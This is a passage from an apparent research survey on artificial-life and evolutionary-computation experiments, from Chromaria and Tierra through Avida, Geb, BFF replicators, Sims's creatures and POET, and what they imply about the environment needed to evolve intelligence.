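The first experiment removed Condition 2 by making the creatures unable to sense one another, so planted bodies no longer created new places to plant. The normal and altered worlds each ran ten times, for 50,000 reproductions per run. The population spread to new places and colors in every normal run and in none of the altered runs. The creatures' positions varied 2.5 times as much in the normal world with one starting creature and 3.4 times as much with another. This result partly follows from the experiment's design, because the altered world offered fewer kinds of ground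 to plant on.

Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, tested Condition 1 in runs of 350,000 reproductions. They tried three levels of strictness and also removed the criterion entirely, so that every creature had offspring. They counted how many of 216 color types appeared among the creatures. The third column below, calculated from the scoring rule, shows how much of the body's color actually had to match.

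| Criterion | Stated match | Color that had to match | Runs | Color types, out of 216 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 80% | 10 | 51 | Very little change |
| Moderate | 87.5% | 50% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady change |
| Forgiving | 75% | Any at all | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviors |
| None | None | None | 10 | 216 | Creatures stopped planting |

When there was a criterion, however strict, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over the run. Without one, creatures gradually lost the ability to try, and many ran into walls. No new bodies appeared on the ground, so the world stopped changing. The creatures still came in every color, but this novelty was not useful.

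The forgiving criterion accepted almost any creature that shared some color with the ground. Creatures still had to wait 25 time steps, move away from their birthplace and try to plant. These requirements were apparently enough to stop their behavior from decaying, so a minimal criterion may work without being very strict.

Under the moderate criterion, creatures filled the ground with mixed colors that were hard to tell apart. Some later creatures ignored color and steered by compass. A more complex environment can thus reward simpler behavior.

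Soros and Stanley's first experiment showed that Condition 2 matters in Chromaria. They concluded that the condition is necessary, but other systems might not need it. A single system that kept producing new forms without a condition would refute the claim that the condition is necessary. Their definition of open-ended evolution requires only continual novelty, so a trivial counterexample already exists. Genomes scored by their number of 1s can keep growing without any minimal criterion and without creating opportunities for one another. Soros and Stanley could exclude such cases as trivial, but then which conditions are necessary would depend on what counts as trivial.

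Chromaria also hasn't run long enough to show that it is open-ended, and these two experiments didn't test Conditions 3 and 4. In her doctoral dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018), Soros describes experiments designed to test the conditions, but says that the field still lacks an empirically validated theory of what open-ended evolution requires.

### Mathematical limits

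A deterministic world with *n* bits of memory and no outside input must repeat itself within 2^*n* steps, because it has only 2^*n* states. Mutations from an ordinary random number generator don't avoid this limit, because the generator is a deterministic program whose memory is part of the *n* bits.

A world of 20 bits has to repeat within about a million steps. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which allows 2^8192 states, or about 10^2466. Even at one FLOP per step, the evolution anchor would allow only 10^41 steps. A world can repeat much sooner than its limit, but if each state led to a randomly chosen next state, a one-kilobyte world would still typically run for about 10^1233 steps before repeating. When a simulation stagnates, it is almost always because its rules have confined it to a small fraction of its possible states, not because it has run out of them.

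Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, divide a system into an "organism" and an environment that influences which rules the organism follows. They call the organism unbounded if its states or rules go longer without repeating than they could in an isolated organism of the same size. They call it innovative if no fixed rule could produce its sequence of states.

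They tested this on a row of cells that are each on (1) or off (0). A cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbors, so there are 256 possible rules. A row of three cells has eight states, so under a fixed rule it must repeat a state within eight steps. If the rule can change, 101 might lead to 110 the first time and to 011 the next, which no fixed rule allows.

The most successful of three ways to vary the rule made the changes depend on the organism's own state, and it was the only one that kept working as the system grew. This is some evidence that a world that responds to its organisms is better for continued evolution than one that changes independently of them. But the cells don't reproduce or undergo selection, and the definitions don't require complexity to increase. Nobody can check whether a large system is unbounded, since a row of 100 cells would have to run for more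 than 10^30 steps, so Adams and colleagues suggest measuring innovation instead.

The limit of 2^*n* steps disappears if a world has infinitely many possible states, but *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) identifies another limit. Anyone who knows a deterministic world's rules, its starting state and the number of steps *t* can compute its present state. The shortest description of that state therefore needs only a fixed number of bits, plus about log2 *t* bits to specify *t*. After 10^41 steps, that adds only about 136 bits and a small overhead.

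A world with simple rules and a simple start therefore always has a short description, even if brains have evolved in it. Finding the brains from that description could require rerunning the world's whole history. The length of the shortest description is so a poor measure of what evolution has achieved, and by that measure random strings are the most complex. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues instead use measures by which random strings are simple. They prove that, by these measures, complexity can keep growing without large drops only if the system is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can answer certain questions about its future, such as when it will reach its more complex states.

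This suggests that a programmer may have to run such a world to find out what evolves there. Intelligence could still evolve on a finite computer, because it doesn't require endless evolution.

The computer scientist David Ackley argues for worlds that can grow without limit. He wants hardware built from identical tiles, so that people can always add more without redesigning the machine. Such a machine can't depend on a central clock, and some of its tiles will always be failing, so its organisms have to tolerate faults. This would force them to become robust, which is Taylor's first requirement. That is a stronger argument for Ackley's approach than the fact that unlimited space removes the limit on the number of states, because that limit was never the practical obstacle.

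### Why being able to express complexity is not enough

A world with very simple rules can be computationally universal, meaning that with the right starting pattern and enough space and time it can perform any computation a computer can. Conway's Game of Life is universal, and so is Rule 110, a rule for a row of cells that takes only eight bits to specify. If a computer program can be intelligent, a world with rules this simple can contain intelligence.

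The Game of Life has no built-in reproduction or selection, so improvements can't accumulate until a pattern that can copy itself appears. If the simplest such pattern needed 1,000 particular cells to be right, a random arrangement of those cells would have a one in 10^301 chance of being correct. A modest-sized grid that starts at random usually settles into stationary and blinking patterns within some thousands of steps.

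Von Neumann designed a pattern in a cellular automaton that can build copies of itself, and in principle it could have more complex offspring. Yet Taylor calls such automata "evolutionary non-starters", because they don't maintain or repair themselves and their neighbors can easily disrupt them. Universality helps meet his second requirement, variety, but doesn't guarantee robust individuals, viable mutations or a drive to change. A universal world can also be hard to identify, and Cisneros says it is still uncertain which features would let an artificial system follow a path like natural evolution's.

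### Rich surroundings or other organisms

Some researchers think the environment has to be rich from the start, though a rich environment doesn't help much if organisms gain nothing by using it. Standish reports the common view that populations in Tierra and Avida quickly exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment. Avida's researchers enriched its environment by rewarding arithmetic operations, and the programs became more complex. Tierra's creator, Tom Ray, tried to use the Internet as a ready-made complex environment. When Standish wrote, Ray's team had kept organisms with the digital equivalent of several cells alive despite mutations, but had not seen the growth in complexity they wanted.

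Tasks that a programmer supplies also run out. Soros and Stanley argue that no designer could write an endless series of tasks, so organisms have to create new opportunities for one another.

On this second view, simple rules are enough if organisms become one another's environment. Adams and colleagues argue for it by observing that Earth receives fairly simple and uniform inputs, such as sunlight, so the complexity of life probably arose from within. This accounts for what enters the biosphere, but not for Earth's chemistry, which was already very rich. Taylor stresses that the physical world gives organisms an enormous range of phenomena to exploit, including through newly evolved senses and limbs.

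A simple arms race shows why other organisms may not be enough. Suppose predators catch prey whose color matches their own, and there are 256 colors. The prey keep changing color and the predators keep following, so evolution never stops, but no organism becomes more complex. If we replace the colors with codes of any length, the codes can grow forever, but the organisms still only match codes. They can evolve traps, disguises or alliances only if the world allows other ways to catch prey and escape. Soros and Stanley similarly warn that predators that simply bump into prey may be too limited.

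The second view therefore seems right about where lasting pressure comes from, and the first seems right about what the world must allow. A world could start almost empty, as long as its rules allow kinds of interaction that nobody listed in advance. Such rules are hard to program because, in artificial worlds, eating, fighting and mating are usually separate built-in actions.

Interacting with other agents could also reward intelligence in a way that fixed tasks don't, because a rival that learns is harder to predict than a wall and may become harder still as it evolves. Other agents also add relatively little computation, since the programmer already has to run their controllers. Coevolution can keep up the pressure to change, but something else has to make intelligence the best response, because an arms race can just as easily reward speed, armor or poison. Trees compete for light by growing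 taller, and most lineages on Earth have coevolved with others for hundreds of millions of years without evolving large brains.

### The search for a minimum

There is no accepted minimum for how complex an environment must be to support open-ended evolution or to produce intelligence. Recent work has mostly approached the problem in other ways. For example, *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) uses Lenia, a version of the Game of Life with continuous values instead of on-off cells. Its method ranks patterns on several measures at once, so that patterns with different strengths can survive. This produced a diverse population and "may enable" open-ended evolution, but the study changes how selection works in an existing world and doesn't look for the simplest world that would be enough.

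A failed run is weak evidence about the minimum environment evolution needs, because the population may have been too small, the encoding poor or the run too short. A successful run would show that its environment was sufficient, though perhaps far more complex than necessary. Researchers could then simplify that environment one property at a time until evolution stopped, much as Soros and Stanley removed a condition from Chromaria, but they have no simulation that evolved intelligence to start from.

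## What self-replicating programs have evolved

A self-replicating program copies itself in a computer's memory, where it competes with other programs for space and processor time. These programs can evolve without a fitness function, because the ones that copy themselves fastest leave the most copies. Researchers have run populations of them for more than thirty years, and the results show where evolution in a computer tends to stall.

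### Tierra

The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra around 1990. Its world is a block of memory he called the soup. An operating system runs each program for a short time in turn, and when the memory is full, a routine called the reaper removes old or defective programs. Random bit flips cause mutations.

Ray himself wrote the first program, an ancestor with 80 instructions. It finds its beginning and end, reserves memory for a daughter, copies itself there, separates from the daughter and starts again. Forty-eight of the instructions do nothing when they run (Ray, 1995). They form twelve labels of four instructions each, which mark places in the code. A program jumps to another place by searching the memory for a matching label. If it finds the label in a neighbor's code, it runs that code instead of its own.

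Parasites evolved to exploit this. They had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbor's to copy themselves. This left them only about 45 instructions long. In the run that Standish analysed, a program of that length had appeared by about the two-millionth instruction. Some hosts then became immune. Others became hyper-parasites, which took over the processor time of any parasite that ran their code. Later programs could reproduce only in groups of cooperating neighbors, and cheats then evolved that slipped in between members of a group and used them to reproduce.

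According to the University of Delaware magazine Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. The largest had over 23,000 instructions, but the larger programs quickly went extinct.

Ray had programmed none of these strategies, but each was a way to copy faster or to exploit another program's copying. No other behavior gave a program an advantage in Tierra, and new forms eventually stopped appearing. Complexity did not increase in Standish's run, which lasted six billion instructions, or about six million births if each birth takes about 1,000 instructions. Standish points out that the run was not especially long, and that complexity might take much longer to build up in the unused parts of the genomes.

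### Avida

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began Avida in 1993. It gives each program its own protected memory, which rules out Tierra's kind of parasite. Programs can earn extra processor time by doing calculations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complicated ability evolves.

They rewarded programs for computing any of nine logic functions, each of which takes one or two 32-bit strings and produces another. The programs had only one built-in logic instruction, nand, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so they had to build every function out of nand and instructions for moving data around. The hardest function, EQU, gives 1 wherever the two inputs agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. A program earned nothing for a function if even one of the 32 output bits was wrong.

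| Functions | Fewest nand operations | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets about 34 million (2^25) times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could only reproduce. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 35 of them blank. A run lasted about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction, or 10^10 executed instructions in total. The logic function EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

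Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population in detail. EQU appeared at the 111th step, where a step is a birth at which the child's genome differed from its parent's. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. The lineage had crossed a narrow fitness valley, and was lucky to get the mutation that produced EQU before the damaged program died out.

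A single mutation completed EQU, but the function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions, so most of the instructions for EQU were in place before the program received any reward for it.

To see how much the rewards for simpler functions mattered, the researchers removed one or two of them at a time and ran ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34 percent) overall. It evolved in 46 percent of populations when every function earned a reward, but the difference could be due to chance.

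When only EQU earned a reward, it evolved in none of 50 populations, even though these populations tested more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. Fifty failures don't prove that EQU cannot evolve this way, since they are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6 percent, but rewarding simpler functions clearly made a large difference.

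### Whether the experimenters supplied the steps

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature that could be built on simpler useful ones, and replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their reply seems right about biology. They also hadn't prescribed a route, since the 23 populations took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU, and no simpler function was present in all of the immediate parents.

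The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to evolve intelligence, because nobody can list the intermediate steps to reward, the way these researchers could for EQU. The list can have gaps, which is encouraging. But the experiment removed either at most two of the eight simpler rewards or all eight, so it doesn't show how many could be missing before EQU stopped evolving. Also, once a program in Avida performed all nine functions, it could gain nothing more except by copying itself more efficiently.

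### Geb

Alastair Channon's Geb is a two-dimensional world of agents that move around, fight and reproduce. Each agent has a small neural network that develops according to the agent's genes and controls its actions. Which behaviors succeed depends on what the other agents do, not on a list of rewarded tasks, so selection changes as the population evolves.

In 2001, Channon reported that Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to pass the activity-statistics test for unbounded evolution, which compares how long genes last with how long they would last by chance. He then looked for weaknesses in the test and proposed an improved version. It resets the control population to match the real one after each measurement, so that the two don't drift apart by accident, and corrects each gene's activity separately. Geb passed this version as well.

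*Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) reports that Stout and Spector tried to break the test by looking for systems that were obviously unlike life but would still pass. They concluded that the correction for each gene is particularly important for avoiding false results. This supports Geb's result, but useful genes could keep accumulating without the agents doing anything clever. Channon reports following, fighting, fleeing and mimicking, and admits that it is hard to see what else the agents may have evolved to do.

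His 2019 experiment is the most direct test of whether a larger world helps. He measured an agent's complexity by the number of different genes that helped develop its network. The worlds ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 80 by 80, with at most one agent per square, and the limit on network size ranged from 20 neurons to 160. He ran each of the 16 combinations of world size and network limit 20 times, with billions of reproductions per run, and the runs took years.

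Enlarging only the world or only the networks raised the complexity of the most complex agent up to a point, after which it levelled off. When both grew together, complexity kept rising throughout the tested range, but only with the logarithm of their size, so each doubling added about the same number of genes.

Selection may not have caused this rise. *How Evolution Guides Complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) describes Stephen Jay Gould's argument that chance is enough to explain the growth of complexity in the history of life. Channon argues that his controls rule out two such explanations for Geb. Enlarging the networks alone should have produced the rise if larger networks were just accumulating useless genes, and enlarging the world alone should have produced it if larger populations just contained more extreme individuals.

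This rules out each explanation on its own, but perhaps not the two combined. The most extreme value in a random sample often grows with the logarithm of the sample's size, and larger networks could allow more extreme agents. Channon's earlier results suggest that selection preserves many of Geb's genes, but they don't show what caused the rise in complexity.

### Replicators from random programs

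Ray and the Avida team wrote their first replicators by hand. *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, tests whether replicators can arise from random programs. Each program is a string of 64 bytes in BFF, a version of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. A few byte values are instructions that move a pointer, change or copy a byte, or repeat a loop, and the rest do nothing.

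The soup contains 131,072 of these strings. The system repeatedly joins two strings end to end, runs them as one program, and separates them. Code and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. No fitness function rewards copying, but a program that happens to copy itself over its partners becomes more common.

In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, the soup suddenly transitioned to self-replicators within 16,000 epochs. Each program interacts about once per epoch, so these transitions took at most about a billion interactions. The researchers detected the transition by compressing the soup, which shrinks to a much smaller size once it is full of copies.

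Replicators also appeared in Forth and in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor, but not in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, so how easily replication begins depends heavily on the language. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that replicators of this kind mainly copy a description, while the host system does the construction. It also reports that John Koza had earlier found self-replicating programs in Lisp by random search. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea back further, to Nils Barricelli, whose replicators emerged from populations of simple interacting elements.

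*Computational Life* argued that interactions between programs are an effective way to find replicators. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including two of the researchers behind the earlier work, question this in *BFF*. They built a detector that runs a program several times alongside random data and checks whether it still produces copies. This let them identify the first replicator even if it died out before taking over. They used a slightly different version of BFF and compared the soup with random sampling.

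| Source of programs | Programs tested per replicator found |
|---|---|
| Interactions in the soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, with the byte frequencies that the soup produces | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted as an instruction | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can start the two pointers one program apart, ready to copy. One in 29 million random strings is a replicator, which is about as likely as guessing 25 bits correctly, so the first replicator in BFF needs very little luck.

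Knierim and colleagues conclude that random mutation is at least as good as interaction at finding replicators, but this is true only if the mutations favor useful bytes. When they changed 1 percent of the bytes at a time, close to the rate in the soup, the best distribution of byte values needed about a million programs, far fewer than the soup. People who knew which bytes were instructions chose the distributions that did better than the soup. With every byte value equally likely, mutation needed 440 million programs. With the soup's own byte frequencies, it needed 19 million, almost four times as many as the soup.

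The experiment does show that finding a replicator is a different problem from getting it to spread, because mutating programs separately can produce a replicator but cannot make it take over. Knierim and colleagues also prevented the soup from building programs out of pieces it had already assembled and copied. Replicators no longer took over, but they still appeared, which weakens the idea that simpler parts gradually combine into the soup's first replicators.

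### Replicators that also solve problems

After the transition, the programs in *Computational Life* compete only to copy themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also rewarded programs for calculating polynomials. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 niches, each with its own polynomial, such as a quadratic or a cubic. A program that gave the right answers to three test inputs had a 100 percent chance of interacting with another program, minus a small deduction for slow calculation. A program that failed had a 30 percent chance. Correct answers didn't cause a program to be copied, so programs still had to evolve a way to reproduce.

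Both abilities evolved within a million epochs. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later replicators copied themselves with only a few bytes, which left room for calculation. These eventually took over even without tasks, because mutations damaged them less often, but they took over sooner with tasks.

The arrangement of the niches mattered most. Programs evolved to solve quadratic and cubic polynomials when 5 percent of interactions were with programs drawn from the whole population. Solutions to easy polynomials spread to other niches and became starting points for harder ones. When the niches were completely separate, programs solved only first-degree polynomials. Drawing half of the partners from the whole population also made programs less likely to solve the harder tasks.

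As a control, Cicala and colleagues gave one task at a time to the entire population, so each task had 32 times as many programs working on it. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all of them among the easiest. Giving partial credit for numerically close answers made no significant difference.

This suggests that graded rewards are useful when they favor parts that the harder task can use. In Avida, the simpler functions provided working parts for EQU, but a program can get numerically close to a cubic without containing anything that helps to calculate it exactly. The researchers then trained the whole population on a sequence of tasks. It did markedly better on quadratics and cubics when the sequence followed the ancestry of successful programs than when the tasks simply went from easy to hard. The researchers knew which sequence to use only because programs had already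 evolved along it in the niches.

Programs solved more of the hard tasks when the researchers supplied perfect copying instead of requiring replication to evolve from scratch, because all 32 bytes were then free for calculation. In a larger version with 64 niches, programs evolved to calculate polynomials up to the sixth degree. Cicala and colleagues say that the 32-byte limit and the lack of any way for programs to cooperate capped how complex the solutions could become.

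### Whether larger runs help

| System | Scale | Most complex result | Where progress stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra, in Standish's run | 6 × 10^9 instructions | Parasites and their exploiters | Genomes grew longer but not more complex |
| Avida, in the 2003 experiment | 3,600 programs, 10^10 instructions | EQU, along with the eight simpler functions | No further functions to reward |
| Geb | Up to 6,400 agents, billions of reproductions | Following, fighting, fleeing and mimicking | Complexity rose only with the logarithm of scale |
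| *Computational Life* | 131,072 programs, up to 10^9 interactions | Programs that copy themselves | No reward for anything but copying |
| Cicala and colleagues | 524,288 programs, 10^6 epochs | Cubic polynomials, or sixth-degree ones with 64 niches | 32-byte programs that could not cooperate |

None of these systems has produced general problem solving. An Avida program that performs EQU cannot do arithmetic, and a program that calculates one polynomial cannot learn another during its lifetime. These systems evolved programs without language models, which some recent experiments use to write competing programs for Core War.

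Cicala and colleagues' tests could have taken up to about 8 × 10^14 instructions, tens of thousands of times more than the Avida run. If we count an instruction as one FLOP, that is still more than 26 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. The failures therefore don't rule out success in a vastly larger run.

*Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites Channon's results as evidence that a lack of computing power at least partly limits artificial life. But larger searches did not always do better. Avida's populations tested more genotypes when only EQU earned a reward, yet never evolved EQU, and Cicala and colleagues' undivided populations did worse than niches 1/32 their size.

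Complexity in Geb also grows only logarithmically, so each further gain requires a much larger simulation. Going from a 10-by-10 world with 20 neurons per agent to an 80-by-80 world with 160 means doubling both the world's side length and the neurons per agent three times. Three more doublings would add about as much complexity again, but would require 64 times as many agents with eight times as many neurons each, or 512 times as many neurons in total. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times Grok 4's training run. If the trend continued, simulating that many times as many neurons would raise complexity by only about five times the gain from the first three doublings.

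That is a long extrapolation from one small system, and gene count does not measure intelligence. Still, Channon thinks that evolving anything about as complex as living things in a feasible time will almost certainly require complexity to grow faster with scale. He suggests looking for conditions that produce major transitions, such as the one from single cells to animals. Since no simulation could start from the beginning of the universe, he expects programmers to build in some of the results of earlier transitions.

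## What evolved bodies and controllers have achieved

Some researchers have evolved self-replicating programs, whose environment consists of memory addresses and instructions. Others have evolved agents with bodies in simulated physical worlds, where moving, seeing and grasping matter as they did when animals evolved.

### Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims, then at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, evolved creatures that could swim, walk, jump and follow a light. Evolution produced both their bodies, which were made of blocks, and their controllers.

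Each genome was a set of linked nodes. Each node described a rigid block, the neurons inside it, and the joint that attached it to its neighbor. A node could link to itself, or several times to another node, so a genome could describe a flipper and its neurons once and produce four copies. Some neurons added or compared signals, some stored them, and others produced a steady wave, which is useful for paddling. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of a light.

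A typical population had 300 creatures. The program simulated each one for about ten seconds and scored it, for example on how fast it swam. The best fifth survived, and their offspring replaced the rest. About 40 percent of the offspring had one parent, and the others combined the genomes of two. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors. Each generation added 240 new creatures, so such a run tested only about 24,000 designs.

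Many swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, but some wound through the water like snakes. Walkers crawled, hopped or moved like inchworms. When Sims put a water snake on land and continued the run, its descendants evolved to crawl. He could lead the best light-followers along any path by moving the light, so their controllers did more than replay a fixed list of movements. *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994) replaced the fixed tests with contests in which creatures fought for control of a cube.

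Evolution also exploited mistakes in the tests. Falling over is a quick way to move, so Sims had to let walkers topple and settle before he started measuring. He warned that creatures would inevitably find any bug in the physics that gave them free energy. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes outtakes of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

### Why faster computers were not enough

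Sims's 32 processors could perform at most about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, so a three-hour run took no more than about 4 × 10^13 FLOP. A desktop computer running at 10^12 FLOP/s could do this in 45 seconds. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* describes how several groups had reproduced his results on ordinary PCs by 2001, and some had extended them. But evolved swimmers have not become general problem solvers despite three decades of faster computers, and there are several competing explanations for this.

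One limitation is that the tests don't reward intelligence. A creature scored on swimming speed gains nothing by planning or remembering, however long the run lasts. Cisneros argues that most evolutionary algorithms obscure a crucial part of natural evolution by using explicit fitness functions and hard-coded building blocks.

Larry Yaeger's Polyworld, another simulation from 1994, had no fitness function. Its agents lived on a flat plane, had to find food and mates, and could attack one another. They saw their surroundings as a strip of colored pixels. Genes determined the layout of each agent's neural network, and the network's connections changed with experience. In some populations, agents crowded together and mated with, killed and ate one another, so they hardly had to search for food or mates. Yaeger and his colleagues later found that the complexity of the agents' neural activity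 rose while a population was adapting, then levelled off once its behavior was good enough. In control runs without selection, random drift eventually produced more complexity than selection did. Removing the fitness function therefore didn't solve the problem, perhaps because the world still offered little that a cleverer agent could use.

A second explanation is that a controller adapted to one body usually works badly in another, so a promising new body tends to lose to the old one before its controller has adapted to it. The population then settles on a body early, and after that only the way it moves improves.

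The third explanation is limited computation. If agents have to learn during their lives, every test includes a full course of training. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, note that earlier researchers often kept the computation down by using controllers with no more than 100 parameters, restricting the possible bodies, or testing only on flat ground. Research money has also gone mostly to gradient descent, so nobody has tried evolving creatures with close to as much computation as is used for language models.

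More computation should help even in the same world if the main obstacle is the amount of computation required, while a more demanding world should help even with the same computation if the obstacle is the tests.

### Bodies evolved on harder terrain

Gupta and colleagues tested the second prediction by evolving bodies in three environments. In the first, agents had to run forward on flat ground. The second added hills, steps and rubble, arranged differently for every attempt. In the third, agents also had to push a box across this kind of terrain to a target.

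Each body had a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, and mutations could add or remove limbs or change their size, density and joints. Bodies had to be symmetrical, which makes balancing easier, but about 10^18 were still possible. Every new body received a neural network with random connections, which learned to control it by reinforcement learning over 5 million time steps. A body's fitness was its performance at the end of this training. Offspring inherited their parent's body but nothing the parent had learned.

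The population had 576 members. The program repeatedly picked four at random, mutated a copy of the fittest, trained the copy, and removed the oldest member. Selection was asynchronous, with 288 bodies training at once. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over an average of ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processor cores.

The researchers then took the ten best bodies from each environment, gave them new random networks, and trained them on eight new tasks, such as patrolling between two points, climbing a slope and moving a ball. Bodies that had evolved to push boxes over rough ground did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from both rough environments had a larger advantage when training was only a fifth as long. These bodies were more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control.

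Gupta and colleagues' study provides the most direct experimental evidence that a more complex environment can produce agents that learn new tasks faster. But only the bodies evolved, and every agent had the same kind of network and learning algorithm, so the study doesn't show that more complex environments evolve better brains or better ways of learning. Gupta and colleagues use "morphological intelligence" to mean how much a body helps its controller learn.

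The advantage may also come from similarity between the environments and the tests. Two of the eight tests involve moving an object, and the bodies that did well on them evolved in the environment with a box. Bodies evolved on rough ground without a box beat those evolved on flat ground on five of the six tests of agility and stability, but did no better at moving objects. A harder environment therefore seems to help mainly with the abilities it selects for. The researchers compared only three environments, each harder than the last in a way they chose, so the results cannot show how quickly the benefit grows with complexity or whether it eventually stops growing. They describe the result as a "proof of concept".

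Evolution also made learning faster within each environment. The time the best lineages needed to reach a given standard halved within about ten generations, although selection was based only on final performance. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which descendants more easily acquire abilities that their ancestors had to learn slowly, without inheriting what their ancestors learned. It happened on flat ground too, so it didn't depend on a complex environment. *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) reports a related result, in which the speed that robots gained through learning grew steadily over 30 generations.

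Newer work avoids training every body separately. In 2025 Luke Strgar and Sam Kriegman used gradient descent to train a single controller for a wide range of bodies, then evolved bodies that it could operate immediately. Testing each body took less computation, which made a larger search possible. The researchers still had to protect the variety of bodies, because when they instead trained the controller and evolved the bodies together from the start, the population converged on similar bodies that were easy for one controller to steer.

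### Evolving the obstacle course

Gupta and colleagues had to choose their three environments by hand, whereas the algorithm in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generates its own. Wang and colleagues argue that agents competing at a fixed task will never evolve the ability to write poetry or invent mathematics, however good their opponents become, so the environment, and ultimately what it rewards, has to change as well.

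POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker in a flat, two-dimensional world. The walker's body never changes. Its neural network receives 24 measurements, ten of them from rangefinders that detect the ground ahead, and controls four joints. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a course of flat ground and an agent whose network has random connections.
2. At intervals, pick courses whose agents score at least 200 points and mutate copies of them, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps.
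3. Test an agent on each new course. Discard courses where it scores below 50, which are too hard, or above 300, which are too easy. Give priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
4. Improve every agent on its own course with one step of an evolution strategy, which tests 512 altered copies.
5. At intervals, try each agent on the other courses. If it beats the agent already there, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of it takes over that course.
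6. When there are more than 20 courses, remove the oldest. Repeat from step 2.

Courses evolve by mutation and selection, while an evolution strategy trains the agents. An agent solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

The researchers took five difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents directly on each. They made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 steps of the same evolution strategy. No attempt scored more than 40 points. The agents learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because they lost 100 points if they fell but received no penalty for standing still.

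They also tried a conventional curriculum, which started on flat ground and gradually made the course more like the target. It often succeeded on the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed on the two harder ones.

Transfer between courses explains much of the difference. One agent had learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. A copy of the jumping agent moved back to the flat course and scored 349 points there after further training. An agent that kept the crouching gait reached only 309 with the same amount of training. In three full runs, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace an agent succeeded. In three runs without transfer, POET solved none of the most difficult kind of course.

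These comparisons favor POET in two ways. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The curriculum also received only as many training steps as POET had spent on the direct line of ancestors leading to the target, while POET had trained agents on up to 19 other courses at the same time, any of which might have supplied a useful skill. The experiment shows that training on varied problems can work better for solving a hard one than training aimed directly at it, but it doesn't show that this takes less computation.

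Enhanced POET, from 2020, made the approach less dependent on its designers. The original POET compared courses by features such as stump height, so each new kind of world would have needed its own measure of novelty. Enhanced POET instead ranks the agents by their performance on each course and counts a course as novel if its ranking is unusual. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first among high stumps.

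A small neural network generates the new version's terrain, which is more varied. The rules for transfers are also stricter. A newcomer replaces the current agent only if it beats the best of that agent's last five scores, both before and after a training step. This prevents replacements due to luck and saves computation, because agents that fail the first test don't need the second.

The walker's legs still limit how wide a gap it can cross. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) let the walker's body evolve too, and found a wider variety of bodies on POET's courses than on courses that people had arranged in order. This suggests that a changing environment can keep a population from settling on one body too early, although the task was still to walk forward.

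### Rich worlds without evolution

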